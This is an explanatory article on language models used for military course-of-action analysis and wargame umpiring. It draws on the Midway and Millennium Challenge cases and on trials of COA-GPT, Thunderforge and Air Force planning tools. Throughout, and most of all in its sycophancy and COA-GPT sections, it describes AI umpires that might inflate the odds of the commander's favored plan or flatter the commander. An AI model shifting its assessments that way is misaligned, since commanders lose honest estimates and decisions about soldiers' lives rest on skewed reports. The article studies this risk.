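# AI course-of-action analysis and wargame adjudication that favors a commander's preferred plan

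## How a military plan is tested before it is adopted

Course-of-action analysis is the stage of military planning at which a commander's staff works out how each of several candidate plans for a mission would fare against an enemy who fights back. Staffs usually do this with a wargame, in which some officers play their own side, others play the enemy, and someone decides what happens when the two meet, which is called adjudication. Staffs are now starting to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for all of these jobs.

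If the text given to the model reveals which plan the commander favors, or makes it easy to guess, the model may overrate that plan's chances or play the enemy as weaker than it is. The result then looks like independent support for the plan but partly reflects the commander's own preference. No published experiment appears to have changed only the commander's stated preference and measured the effect on an AI umpire's rulings in a military wargame. Anyone estimating the size of this risk therefore has to rely on experiments in related settings and on what militaries already know about human umpires.

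### From mission to decision

US forces plan by following a written sequence of steps. For operations that combine the services, the sequence is set out in JP 5-0, *Joint Planning*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the keystone document for joint planning in their *Joint Publications Planning Series*. The Army's version, the "military decision-making process", is in Field Manual 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*. The process is the primary one for planning by division staffs, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on how divisions plan for large-scale combat. Joint and Army planners use somewhat different names for the steps, but the order is much the same.

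A brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, might be ordered to seize a bridge before enemy reserves can reach it. The staff first works out what the brigade must do and by when, what forces it has, and how the terrain and the enemy limit its options. The commander then gives guidance. This includes the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation the commander wants at the end. The rest of the guidance may be loose ("have a look at the fords upstream") or may come close to dictating a plan.

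Next the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission, each detailed enough to compare with the others. In *5-30 COA WG Tips*, a short training piece on the wargame, Marine Corps University asks staffs to keep checking that each plan is suitable (it would accomplish the mission), feasible (the unit has the means and time), acceptable (the result justifies the likely losses), distinguishable (it really differs from the other plans) and complete (it covers who does what, when, where and how).

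The staff then wargames each plan in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, in which the friendly side makes a move, the enemy responds, and the friendly side responds in turn. Marine Corps University tells staffs to consider each plan separately at this stage, without comparing it with the others, and to record advantages, disadvantages and risks as they go. A good part of the wargame's purpose is to fix problems in the plan. If the staff discovers that the bridging equipment will arrive six hours after the troops need it, for example, it corrects the timetable and continues.

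The staff compares the plans only after the wargame, using criteria such as speed, expected losses and simplicity. It should have set those criteria before the wargame began, and it may give some more weight than others. The staff then recommends a plan, and the commander may approve it, change it, choose a different one or ask for more work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations", so a commander may choose a plan with poorer odds for reasons that the staff never scored. The problem arises when the commander's preference for a plan changes the odds that the staff reports.

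The analysis can easily come to favor the commander's preferred plan because the process deliberately has the commander speak near the beginning. The U.S. Army insists in its handbook *Military Decision-Making Process* that the process needs the commander's involvement to work, and a staff without guidance can spend days on plans that nobody would ever approve. But by the time the wargame begins, the staff has often heard, or thinks it has heard, which plan the commander wants. Any sign of a preference before the analysis is over counts as a stated preference, whether it is an open remark or a question the commander asks about only one plan.

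Wargaming rules already address the risk that officers will favor the plan they think the commander prefers. One set of rules, reproduced on opanalytics.ca, warns war gamers not to let their sense of "what the commander wants" influence them, and Marine Corps University asks them to stay objective and unbiased. These rules depend entirely on the officers' self-control, because they do nothing to prevent officers from knowing which plan the commander prefers.

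### Who plays and who rules

Shawn Burns, who led the work on the US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook*, uses a definition of a wargame from Peter Perla, a wargame historian and designer. Perla defines it as a model or simulation of warfare, without actual forces, in which events and the decisions of players on opposing sides shape each other. In a briefing, the presenter can describe the plan working from start to finish, but in a wargame the opposing players can disrupt it.

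By convention, the friendly side is blue and the enemy is red. In a staff wargame, blue consists of the officers who would run the real operation, with specialists for areas such as artillery and supply. A red cell plays the enemy. In the Army, this is usually the job of the intelligence officer, who has studied the enemy. In the staff wargame described in Small Wars Journal, however, the head of a separate red team plays the enemy commander throughout. A green cell may represent the civilians in the area.

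Marine Corps University has players use enemy plans that the intelligence section drew up in advance. It also reminds them that the goal is to evaluate each friendly plan, "not for the red cell to win the war game". The reminder is sensible because an officer determined to win may exploit quirks of the map or the rules that no real enemy could. But the red cell still has to press hard enough to find the plan's weak points, and no manual can specify exactly when pressing hard becomes treating the session as a contest.

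Red's freedom also depends on the form of the game. Burns describes one-sided games, in which a control group feeds the players scripted events in place of an opponent, and "1½-sided" games, in which the control group makes up events during play to force the players into particular decisions. The control group decides what the enemy does in both forms, whereas in two-sided games a second team chooses its own moves.

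The umpire (Burns and many others say "adjudicator") is the person, rulebook or model that decides the results of the players' moves. At the Naval War College, a lead adjudicator manages a group of subject experts, who evaluate the moves and send back the results. The umpires may hold information that neither side has, such as the coming weather. A brigade staff working around a map rarely has anything so elaborate. Army doctrine makes the chief of staff or the executive officer the controller of the wargame, and many outcomes emerge from discussion among people who all work for the commander whose plans are being tested.

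An umpire's rulings shape the course of a wargame. *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013) argues that common methods of umpiring give unreliable results on novel problems, and that one of the main causes is the belief that adjudicators are impartial controllers when they are really "dominant players". Suppose blue's plan depends on crossing a river at night. If the umpire rules that the crossing fails, the plan is over by the second turn. If the umpire rules that it succeeds, blue has a battalion in red's rear, red must turn to face it, and every later move follows from that ruling.

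### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication

Umpires have argued for two centuries about how much latitude they should have. According to Epstein's *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, players of early *Kriegsspiel*, the Prussian ancestor of the modern wargame, resolved moves with tables and dice in the 1820s. By the 1870s many umpires used their own judgment instead, because the rules were too slow for real operations. Both approaches are still used, as is a mixture of the two.

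- **Rigid adjudication**: fixed rules determine every result. Burns's example is chess, where a legal capture succeeds whatever an onlooker thinks of the move.
- **Semi-rigid adjudication**: the rules produce a result, and the umpire may adjust or overrule it. For example, a table gives an assault on the bridge six chances in ten, and the umpire cuts this to four because fog has grounded the helicopters.
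- **Free adjudication**: the umpire decides by professional judgment. Burns compares this to judging an art show.

Rigid rules leave less room for the umpire's bias, but they work poorly in situations their designer did not foresee. Free adjudication is simpler to run and can handle whatever the players think up. Burns explains that the Naval War College often uses it because games about whole campaigns depend more on expert judgment than on tables. So for large, unfamiliar problems, where a commander most needs an outside check, professionals tend to choose the method that least restrains a biased umpire.

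Burns also distinguishes closed adjudication, in which the umpires decide among themselves, from open adjudication, in which both sides are present and the results come from a guided discussion. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, published by CSIAC, a US Defense Department information center, describes one way to structure open adjudication. A player argues that a move should work, the opposition gives reasons why it should not, the umpire assigns a probability of success, and a dice roll decides the outcome. Because the dice are fair, any bias the umpire has toward one side must enter through the assigned probability, where reviewers can look for it afterwards.

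The same three kinds of adjudication apply when the umpire is software. In Epstein's scheme, an AI judge is rigid if it applies a fixed scoring rule, semi-rigid if it may depart from a scoring guide within bounds and with a stated reason, and free if it grades the whole thing at its own discretion. He adds that the common arrangement, in which the model receives a scoring guide and then chooses the score, is closest to free. He offers no survey to support this reading of common practice, but it is a useful warning that giving the umpire a written guide does not make the adjudication rigid.

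### Language models, prompts and sycophancy

In January 2026 the U.S. Army reported that division staffs struggle to man their planning cells, which makes an automated assistant appealing. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful. When it answers, it draws only on its training and on the prompt, which is the text it receives beforehand. In a planning tool, the prompt may contain the developer's standing instructions, the mission, reports on the enemy, the candidate plans, earlier exchanges with the staff and a question. It will often include the commander's guidance too, because the model could hardly write a plan that serves the commander's purpose without it. Any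 part of the prompt can influence any part of the answer, so a sentence included to explain the mission can also affect the odds the model gives to a river crossing.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence supports. Suppose an officer asks a model for the odds that a night river crossing will succeed, and it answers 60 percent. The officer asks again with the same map and the same enemy, but mentions that the general favors the crossing, and the model answers 75 percent. The 15-point increase is sycophancy if the model gives steady answers when nobody mentions the general and the general's enthusiasm carries no information about the river. But a general who walked the riverbank yesterday may know something that the map does not show, in which case some change in the answer is reasonable.

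### Plan A and Plan B

The brigade's staff has produced two plans for taking the bridge. Plan A, which the commander favors, has five steps: find an unguarded ford upstream, get a battalion across by night, cut the road behind the bridge, take the bridge from the rear, and hold it until help arrives. Plan B is a frontal attack with four steps: silence the guns on the far bank, clear the near bank, rush the bridge, and hold it.

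Give every step an 80 percent chance of success, and treat the steps as independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the chances of the next. A plan succeeds only if all of its steps do, which means multiplying the chances together:

Plan A: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33 percent

Plan B: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41 percent

Plan A's steps are no harder than Plan B's, but it has one more, which reduces its chance of success by a fifth. Few staff wargames produce a percentage, and playing each plan once would hardly reveal a gap of this size anyway. If the staff plays each plan once and rolls dice for every step, B succeeds and A fails 28 percent of the time, A succeeds and B fails 19 percent of the time, and both succeed or both fail the remaining 53 percent of the time. Because the better plan often doesn't look better, much of the decision is left to somebody's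 judgment.

Real steps are rarely independent, either. If the enemy fails to notice the night crossing, the road behind the bridge is probably lightly held. If a successful crossing raises the chances of cutting the road and taking the bridge to 90 percent each, Plan A has a 41 percent chance of success, the same as Plan B. But the crossing might also use up ammunition that the battalion needs to hold the bridge, which would push Plan A below 33 percent. If the staff knows only that each step has an 80 percent chance overall, and not how the steps depend on one another, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent for Plan A and from 20 to 80 percent for Plan B.

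An umpire who credits Plan A with the benefits of surprise may therefore be right, but an umpire who wants to please the commander can make the same argument and arrive at the same 41 percent. One way to test for this bias is to keep the river, the forces and the enemy the same, add a sentence to the prompt saying that the commander likes Plan A, and see whether the 33 and the 41 change.

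## How human umpires and staffs have favored the command's plan

Nobody can run that test on the human umpires of past wargames, because each game happened once and the umpire knew whose plan it was. The baseline has to come from two famous cases and the conclusions of professional wargamers. These are a fairer standard for an AI umpire than an imaginary neutral umpire would be.

### Midway, 1942

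In the first days of May 1942, aboard the battleship *Yamato*, the Japanese navy wargamed its coming attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, the commander behind the operation, hosted the game. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran it and, as chief umpire, had the final say on every ruling.

The Naval War College Museum article *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by curator Rob Doane, gives the usual version of the story. The officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki overruled him and cut the hits to three, which kept the *Akagi* afloat. The *Kaga* still sank, but Ugaki's staff returned her to play for a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. Weeks afterwards, American aircraft sank both ships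 and the force's other two carriers in the real battle. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully call the game "four days of scripted silliness".

Almost everything known about the ruling comes from Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the *Akagi*'s air group, attended all four days of the game, and described them in a book he co-wrote in 1951. He recalled that Ugaki "frequently intervened to set aside rulings made by the umpires", and that every operation in the game went through without the slightest difficulty. No records of the game survive, and no other witness confirms the story of the nine hits. Fuchida is also an unreliable witness. He described Japanese strike aircraft waiting on deck, minutes from takeoff, when the American dive bombers arrived, but according to official records they were in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender. He was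 writing for readers who had little patience left for their wartime leaders.

Even if Fuchida had it right, Ugaki may have made a good ruling. Doane points out that B-17 bombers from Midway attacked the carriers in the real battle and dropped dozens of bombs without a hit, because high-altitude bombers of the time could not hit a maneuvering ship. Dive bombers did the damage. On that evidence, three hits was still generous to the Americans. The *Kaga*'s return can also be defended. A reader's comment under the blog post *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011) relays Alan Zimm's argument that the later game was a chart exercise for the next operation, and that the staff could hardly work through it without the carrier.

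Matthew Caffrey, a wargaming professor quoted in the same post, accepts the point about the B-17s but faults Ugaki for never asking what would happen if the Americans struck first. The blogger replies that this danger did come up in the games, and that Vice Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, received orders as a result to keep half his torpedo bombers armed to attack ships.

A ruling can be right about B-17s and still be made to protect the plan. Fuchida's account suggests that Ugaki never struck out a lucky roll for his own side, but there is no list of the rulings to check. Midway is therefore a good illustration of how an umpire can be biased, but rather weak evidence that Ugaki was.

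### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 is much better documented. Congress ordered the three-week exercise, and US Joint Forces Command, which has since closed, ran it at a cost of $250 million. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. The exercise combined a computer wargame, set in 2007, with live troop maneuvers. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a blue team of 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led a red team of 90 that represented a Gulf power resembling Iraq or Iran. A control group under another retired general, Gary Luck, umpired. The command wanted to test its new concept of "rapid decisive operations", and its head, General Buck Kernan, promised beforehand that red would have free play and could win.

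Blue opened with an ultimatum whose demands included surrender. Van Riper expected an attack to follow and decided to strike first, as soon as the American fleet was in range. His forces fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft keeping radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the warships. The volume of fire overwhelmed the fleet's defenses. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper thought the attack took five or ten minutes.

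Kernan then had the control group refloat the ships. He later said he had to rehearse a "forcible entry", in which troops fight their way into enemy territory. The real paratroopers and Marines taking part were available for only 36 hours.

Van Riper set out his objections that August in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The National Security Archive (2024), which requested the document, says it waited eleven years for the Pentagon to release part of it. Van Riper's account of the refloating differs slightly from the popular one. He wrote that the control group left four ships sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and based its figures on the "minimal ships needed" for blue to continue. A retired Navy officer with 30 years in surface ships had assessed the same attack and found far heavier losses. He later took one cruiser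 off his list because the software had wrongly prevented blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. That correction also helped blue, but he made it to fix a fault in the simulation, not to give blue the ships it needed.

Red faced other restrictions before and after the attack. Van Riper recorded the organizers' reasons along with his complaints:

| What red could not do | The organizers' reason |
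|---|---|
| Lay mines and fire on ships from merchant vessels before the official start | Blue could not revise its orders in the interval |
| Begin major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | The exercise had too few staff to run around the clock |
| Shoot down an airliner in blue's service on 27 July | The computer handling blue's deployment had too little spare memory to change the plan |
| Follow its own commander's orders from 29 July | Blue had not set the conditions for the forcible entry, and the simulation had to match the live maneuvers |

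Most of these are ordinary troubles of a huge exercise, but they all helped blue, even though no one need have intended that. The organizers revised the night rules twice, and the final version let blue's land forces start a fight but not red's. Blue's ships also fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy could have had by then, even if deliveries had come a year early.

Zenko adds that the control group forbade red to fire on the transport aircraft bringing in blue's troops, and told it to put its air defenses in the open, where blue could destroy them. When Van Riper protested, Kernan replied that Van Riper was playing out of character: "The OPFOR would never have done what you did." (The exercise called red the "OPFOR", for opposing force.) Van Riper gave up command after six days and stayed on as an adviser. Blue then achieved most of its objectives.

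Kernan defended the exercise by saying it had never been about winning or losing. He had a point, since sending an airborne force home because some simulated ships sank in the first week would have been absurd. Bell, who had lost the fleet, said everyone learned a great lesson from it. Zenko cautions that most versions of the story come from Van Riper, and that he distrusted the command's ideas before he arrived.

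The defense does not justify what officials claimed afterward. Refloating the fleet let Kernan's troops practice a landing, but the landing was no evidence that the fleet would have survived to deliver them. Senior officials told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts, although the command's own final report, which Zenko quotes, says that red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Similarly, in an exercise the year before called Unified Vision 2001, the control group told Van Riper that blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, though the blue commander never knew where they were. The command then reported to Congress that the exercise supported its concepts.

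### What wargaming specialists concluded

In the notes for a 2011 talk, Downes-Martin explains why he calls umpires "dominant players". He says umpires can get the odds for small tactical fights from physics and long experience, but have neither to rely on for new kinds of campaign. There the umpire has to decide what could happen, which of those things did happen, and how much to tell each side. The umpire knows no more about the subject than the players do, and so ends up inventing the rules during play. In some games, umpires are even supposed to pick the result that gives the players the problem the sponsor wants them to work on.

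He wants analysts to treat umpires as players and study their decisions along with everyone else's. He supports this with general psychology, such as research on overconfidence among experienced people, and has no measurements of umpires at work. The argument is also weaker for a brigade crossing a river, where the staff can use tables and past crossings, than for a nuclear crisis.

In *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), a joint paper from the research organization CNA and the Naval War College, Weuve, Perla and colleagues catalogue the ways a game with achievable aims can fail to meet them. Several closely fit Millennium Challenge: an outcome fixed in advance, rulings that no one wrote down, and analysts "declaring victory" by announcing that the game had validated the concept. Weuve and colleagues also warn that players change their behavior when officials from their own service are watching.

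Robert Rubel, a Naval War College professor whose essay is in an appendix, describes the "hand wave", in which umpires let something happen without checking that it could. He thinks this is sometimes justified, for instance in a game about equipment that does not exist yet, provided that the umpires keep track of what they assumed. He also notes that a military game has to end on a set date, so the director skips ahead and the umpires fill in all the decisions that the players would have made, which makes the game partly a story told by the umpires.

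Rubel recounts a student game in which officers playing blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the simulation gave blue's tactical aircraft only 25 percent effectiveness at night, a figure that dated from before night-vision equipment. Blue's players had every reason to look for this error because it hurt them. Had the program made their aircraft too effective, they would probably have accepted the results, and red might never have learned why it was losing. So even if errors that favor blue and errors that hurt it are equally common at first, those that favor blue are more likely to go uncorrected.

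A working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defense analysts, proposes in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) that the opposite of a valid, useful game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". A plainly useless game does less harm, because nobody acts on it. Half the group therefore worked out how to build a deceptive game on purpose. Their methods included letting the sponsor lead the blue team, appointing supporters of the concept as umpires, using simulations that no one can inspect, and tilting adjudication toward results chosen beforehand.

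The group therefore says that blue must be able to lose, that outsiders should review the design and the adjudication, and that the sponsor may play red but should neither play blue nor umpire. It also advises keeping a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor will accept the findings, without letting those preconceptions drive the play. That advice is harder for any umpire, human or AI, to follow.

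All of this is the judgment of experienced people, many of whom know one another, and several names recur across the works. None of them measured how often umpires favor the command's plan, or by how much. There is therefore no human error rate to compare with an AI umpire's. To get one, a staff would have to give the same moves to human umpires and measure their error rate.

### Three causes, and what a model could inherit

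**Career pressure** is usually the first cause outsiders suspect. Officers' promotions depend on the people whose plans they judge. *Your boss, players and sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2012) lists the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor as senior people who can damage a game. The 2017 working group draws on studies of scientific fraud, where in nearly all cases the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects an experiment to repeat exactly. Wargaming can easily meet all three conditions, though the group adds that this doesn't prove anyone guilty. There is no direct proof of career pressure in either famous case, though it may be relevant that the loudest critic of Millennium Challenge had already retired.

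A language model has no promotion to lose, but sycophancy might still lead it to the same rulings as umpires who fear for theirs. The officers who operate the model also still have careers to protect, and one of them can reword the question until the model gives an answer the general will like.

**Shared assumptions** can lead umpires to favor the command's plan even when nobody is afraid or dishonest. If Ugaki sincerely believed that American bombers would miss, his ruling protected the plan and was also his honest opinion. Kernan may have been just as sincere in thinking that a real enemy would never fight as Van Riper had. A model can pick up such beliefs from its prompt and from its training data, which includes a great deal of writing by and for one side's military. If the staff's intelligence estimate describes the enemy as slow to react at night, an umpire given that estimate will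 probably rule that way. Using one model as blue, red and umpire could introduce the same mistake in all three roles. But a model has been trained on more accounts of failed river crossings than any brigade staff has read, and it might raise a doubt that nobody on the staff shares.

**The need to continue** is the most respectable cause, and it can do as much damage to the odds as the others. Take Plan A from the bridge example, with its 33 percent chance of success. Suppose the umpire puts the battalion across the river whenever the night crossing fails, so that the staff can rehearse the rest. Only four of the five steps can now go wrong:

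Plan A with a guaranteed crossing: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41 percent

Plan A is now even with Plan B, although nobody has lied or even preferred Plan A. If the umpire also rescued one of Plan B's steps, Plan B would rise to 51 percent and keep its lead. The distortion comes from rescuing only one plan and then counting the rescue as a success.

With a model, this cause would come from its instructions, such as a line telling it to keep the exercise moving toward the assault on the bridge. Favoring the plan would be much harder to justify than it was for Kernan, who had paratroopers waiting for the exercise to finish. The staff can let the crossing fail, play that game to its end, and record the result before starting a second game from the far bank. They can also submit the same move to the same umpire again, as Epstein did with his AI judges.

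## What AI planning tools do and what their trials have measured

Developers' published trials of AI planning tools have mostly measured how quickly the tools work and how many of their plans would succeed, although developers could easily have an AI umpire rule on the same move many times. Those measures are reasonable for a tool that only writes plans, because a plan should suit the commander. But some tools also compare plans, play the enemy or rule on moves, and favoring the commander's preferred plan in any of those jobs would distort the odds that the staff reports.

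The table lists the jobs each tool does, as far as public descriptions show. The Thunderforge entries describe what the Pentagon asked for, which may differ from what it has received.

| Tool | Writes plans | Compares plans | Plays the enemy | Umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT (Army research) | Yes | Yes, in the 2026 version | No; a video game did in 2024 | No; a video game did in 2024 |
| DASH tools (Air Force experiments) | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
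| Thunderforge (regional commands) | Yes | Yes | Probably, in simulated wargames | Probably, in simulated wargames |
| Agent Network (Pentagon) | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Army staff college agent | No; officers did | Unclear | Yes | Yes, with officers' corrections |
| WarMatrix (Air Force) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Helps human umpires |
| GenWar (Johns Hopkins) | Writes scenarios | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

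### COA-GPT, from prompt to score

COA-GPT, an experimental planning assistant from the Army Research Laboratory, is the most fully documented of these tools. Its developers, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), printed its instructions in *COA-GPT* and tested it on a river crossing much like the brigade's. They used versions of GPT-4 that are now far out of date, so the scores are no longer current, but the design still matters because the Army is still developing the tool.

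COA-GPT's standing instructions make the model an assistant to military commanders and explain that it will write several plans so that commanders can "iterate on them with you and pick their favorite one". The researchers added a few sentences of doctrine naming the forms of maneuver, such as frontal attack and infiltration, and the basic offensive and defensive tasks. Neither the instructions nor the doctrine tells the model to look for a plan's weaknesses. The template for its answer has it explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable, whereas Marine Corps University gives staffs the same criteria as things to check.

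Next the user describes the mission. In the test, a friendly force of 16 units had to cross a river using its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The model received the exact position of every unit on both sides, which no real staff would have. Some versions also received a picture of the map.

The model then writes a plan with a name, a short description and one order for each friendly unit. A unit can move toward a point, fighting whatever it meets, or attack a particular enemy unit. The software draws the orders as arrows on a map. The commander picks a plan and asks for changes in ordinary language. For consistency, the researchers used the same two requests every time. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to give one bridge to the scouts alone and split the ground forces into two groups, each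 heading for enemy artillery.

In the workflow that Goecks and Waytowich describe, the tool simulates a plan only after the commander has approved it, whereas a staff wargames every candidate before the commander chooses one. The tool would never simulate the plans that the commander passed over, so there would be no other results to compare with those of the approved plan.

The simulation ran in a modified version of *StarCraft II*, a commercial strategy game. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat back over a bridge. Because this adjudication was rigid, a model told which plan the commander preferred might write different orders but could not change the scoring. It could not control the enemy either, which the game's built-in program ran. Enemy units took up fixed positions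 at three crossings and fired at whatever came into range, while one aviation unit flew a set patrol. Goecks and Waytowich call this enemy "simplistic" and want to replace it with one that has its own intentions.

Each version of COA-GPT generated five plans, and researchers ran each plan ten times in a simulated battle. Without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems that had learned the scenario by practice, one of them over 112,000 simulated battles. Feedback raised the scores further, and the best version came within 3.4 percent of the score of a human expert who controlled the units in real time. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other systems, perhaps because its units' orders could not be changed during the battle. The game plays out almost the same way each time a plan is run, so most of the variation came from differences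 among the five plans. The 50 runs per version are therefore weaker evidence than runs of 50 separate plans would be.

Both of the commander's requests turned out to be helpful in this experiment, but the researchers had written them themselves. They counted the tool's compliance as success in following the commander's intent. They didn't test whether the tool would object to a bad request, such as sending the scouts alone against the artillery, so a tool that gave good advice would have scored as well as one that flattered the commander.

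In July 2026 the Army tried a newer version of COA-GPT at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experimental exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The U.S. Army's press release *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), issued during the exercise, quotes program manager Amar Marathe as saying the tool lets leaders "generate and compare" options. Leaders can now convey their intent to the tool by drawing on a shared map. Marathe considers communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle. Progress on it would help the tool write plans, but it would also give the tool more information about which plan the commander hopes will win the comparison.

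The release gives no results. It says researchers can easily swap the tool's components. If those include the language model, a bias check on one version might not apply to the next.

### The Air Force sprints

In the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, software teams build planning tools in about two weeks, and military crews try them in Las Vegas on invented problems. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, said in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that the first of the three 2025 sprints cut average decision time sevenfold. She said the second produced 30 times more recommendations than people did alone, and the third was 90 percent faster than traditional methods while still giving valid recommendations.

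The second sprint showed why trials need to measure more than speed. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports figures that Major General Robert Claude gave to reporters. Human staff wrote three plans for an air strike in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of the AI plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and officers who already like a plan may be slow to notice them.

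The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the best-known comparison. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force release, that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. Henley also reports that raters judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

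Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the effort, explained the limits of that comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent form beforehand, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written material. The human planners had about 20 pages to read, then an hour to solve problems outside their usual training with unfamiliar data. The organizers deliberately kept them under stress. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports the other tools' scores, how many plans the raters judged, or whether the raters knew which plans came from a machine.

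The result is decent evidence that software can write workable plans very quickly once someone has prepared the data, but it is little evidence of how the same tools would judge a plan. The briefing for both people and machines included the commander's intent, and Henley describes the aim of each plan as a sequence of actions in line with that intent. The assignment therefore required plans to fit the commander's intent, and the published comparison has no group that worked without it.

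Later experiments have moved further from this question. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better human-machine teamwork in a related Air Force experiment. The most recent sprint put a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew. In ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, officials discuss the operators' workload and a quicker way to buy software, but give no figures for plan quality.

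### Thunderforge and other headquarters tools

Thunderforge is more ambitious because it covers both writing and testing plans. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave the prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the first users would be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters for US forces in those regions. The military wanted software that could draft plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks.

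The Washington Times (2025) quotes the unit's promise that AI agents, which are models set up to carry out multi-step tasks, would simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". Staffs also revise their plans during a wargame, but a system that has just spent an hour improving the commander's plan begins testing it with a long record of the commander's wishes in its input. It is not public whether Thunderforge withholds that record from its simulated umpire.

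At least one large headquarters has already used a language model to evaluate plans. In May 2025, Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* quoted Bob Stephenson, an Indo-Pacific Command official, as saying the command was "using it now for courses-of-action assessment". The command planned to use Thunderforge days later in Pacific Sentry, its annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Stephenson gave no results from the assessments.

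*Securing America’s Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes a design in which Scale AI's agents would run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test assumptions and "validate" plans. Thousands of runs would remove most of the luck that makes a single wargame a poor guide, but they would not correct a mistake that every run shares. If the software assumes that the enemy never guards an upstream ford, a plan to cross there will tend to do well in every run, even if a real enemy would guard it.

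The most widely advertised result for Thunderforge is the vendor's claim of a 36 percent time saving. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page offering a free book, applies the figure to "strategic and operational planning time". *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of a Breaking Defense item about the same book, gives a narrower version, in which an unnamed "leading defense research organization" found that teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is the early stage at which a staff works out what it has to do, so even if the figure is right, it applies to work done before the staff has any plans to compare.

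An article in War on the Rocks, a defense website, describes a newer Pentagon system called Agent Network, launched in June 2026. It continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, but people still choose the targets. In August the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for the whole workforce. A planner could ask a general chatbot like this which of two plans is better, without the probability tables or procedures that a purpose-built wargame tool might have.

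### AI umpires at work

*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal, is the best public account of a language model umpiring a staff wargame. Two faculty members and four students at the college wrote it, and they use it to argue that the college should adopt the method everywhere. In two groups, 32 student officers wargamed plans for a Pacific campaign against a major power on 12 November 2025. The officers wrote the plans, and an AI agent then decided what happened, including how the enemy reacted.

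The agent used the exercise scenario, joint doctrine, reference books on the enemy and tables of the chances that a missile destroys its target. Each turn, the officers gave it their units' tasks and positions, and it returned a ruling of 800 to 1,200 words covering losses, supplies, new positions and intelligence discoveries. The two groups completed a total of nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two. In the sixth turn, the agent identified a coming fuel shortage that the supply officers had missed.

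The officers also had to correct the agent. They adjusted overly optimistic loss estimates and raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated how many missiles would arrive together. To the officers' credit, they apparently made the fight harder for their own side with these corrections, whereas Rubel's students complained about a simulation error that was hurting them. But the account gives no count of the errors the officers missed. They checked each ruling in a huddle of 60 to 90 seconds, and an 800-word ruling takes about three minutes to read. Unless they had read it beforehand, they had time only for a spot check.

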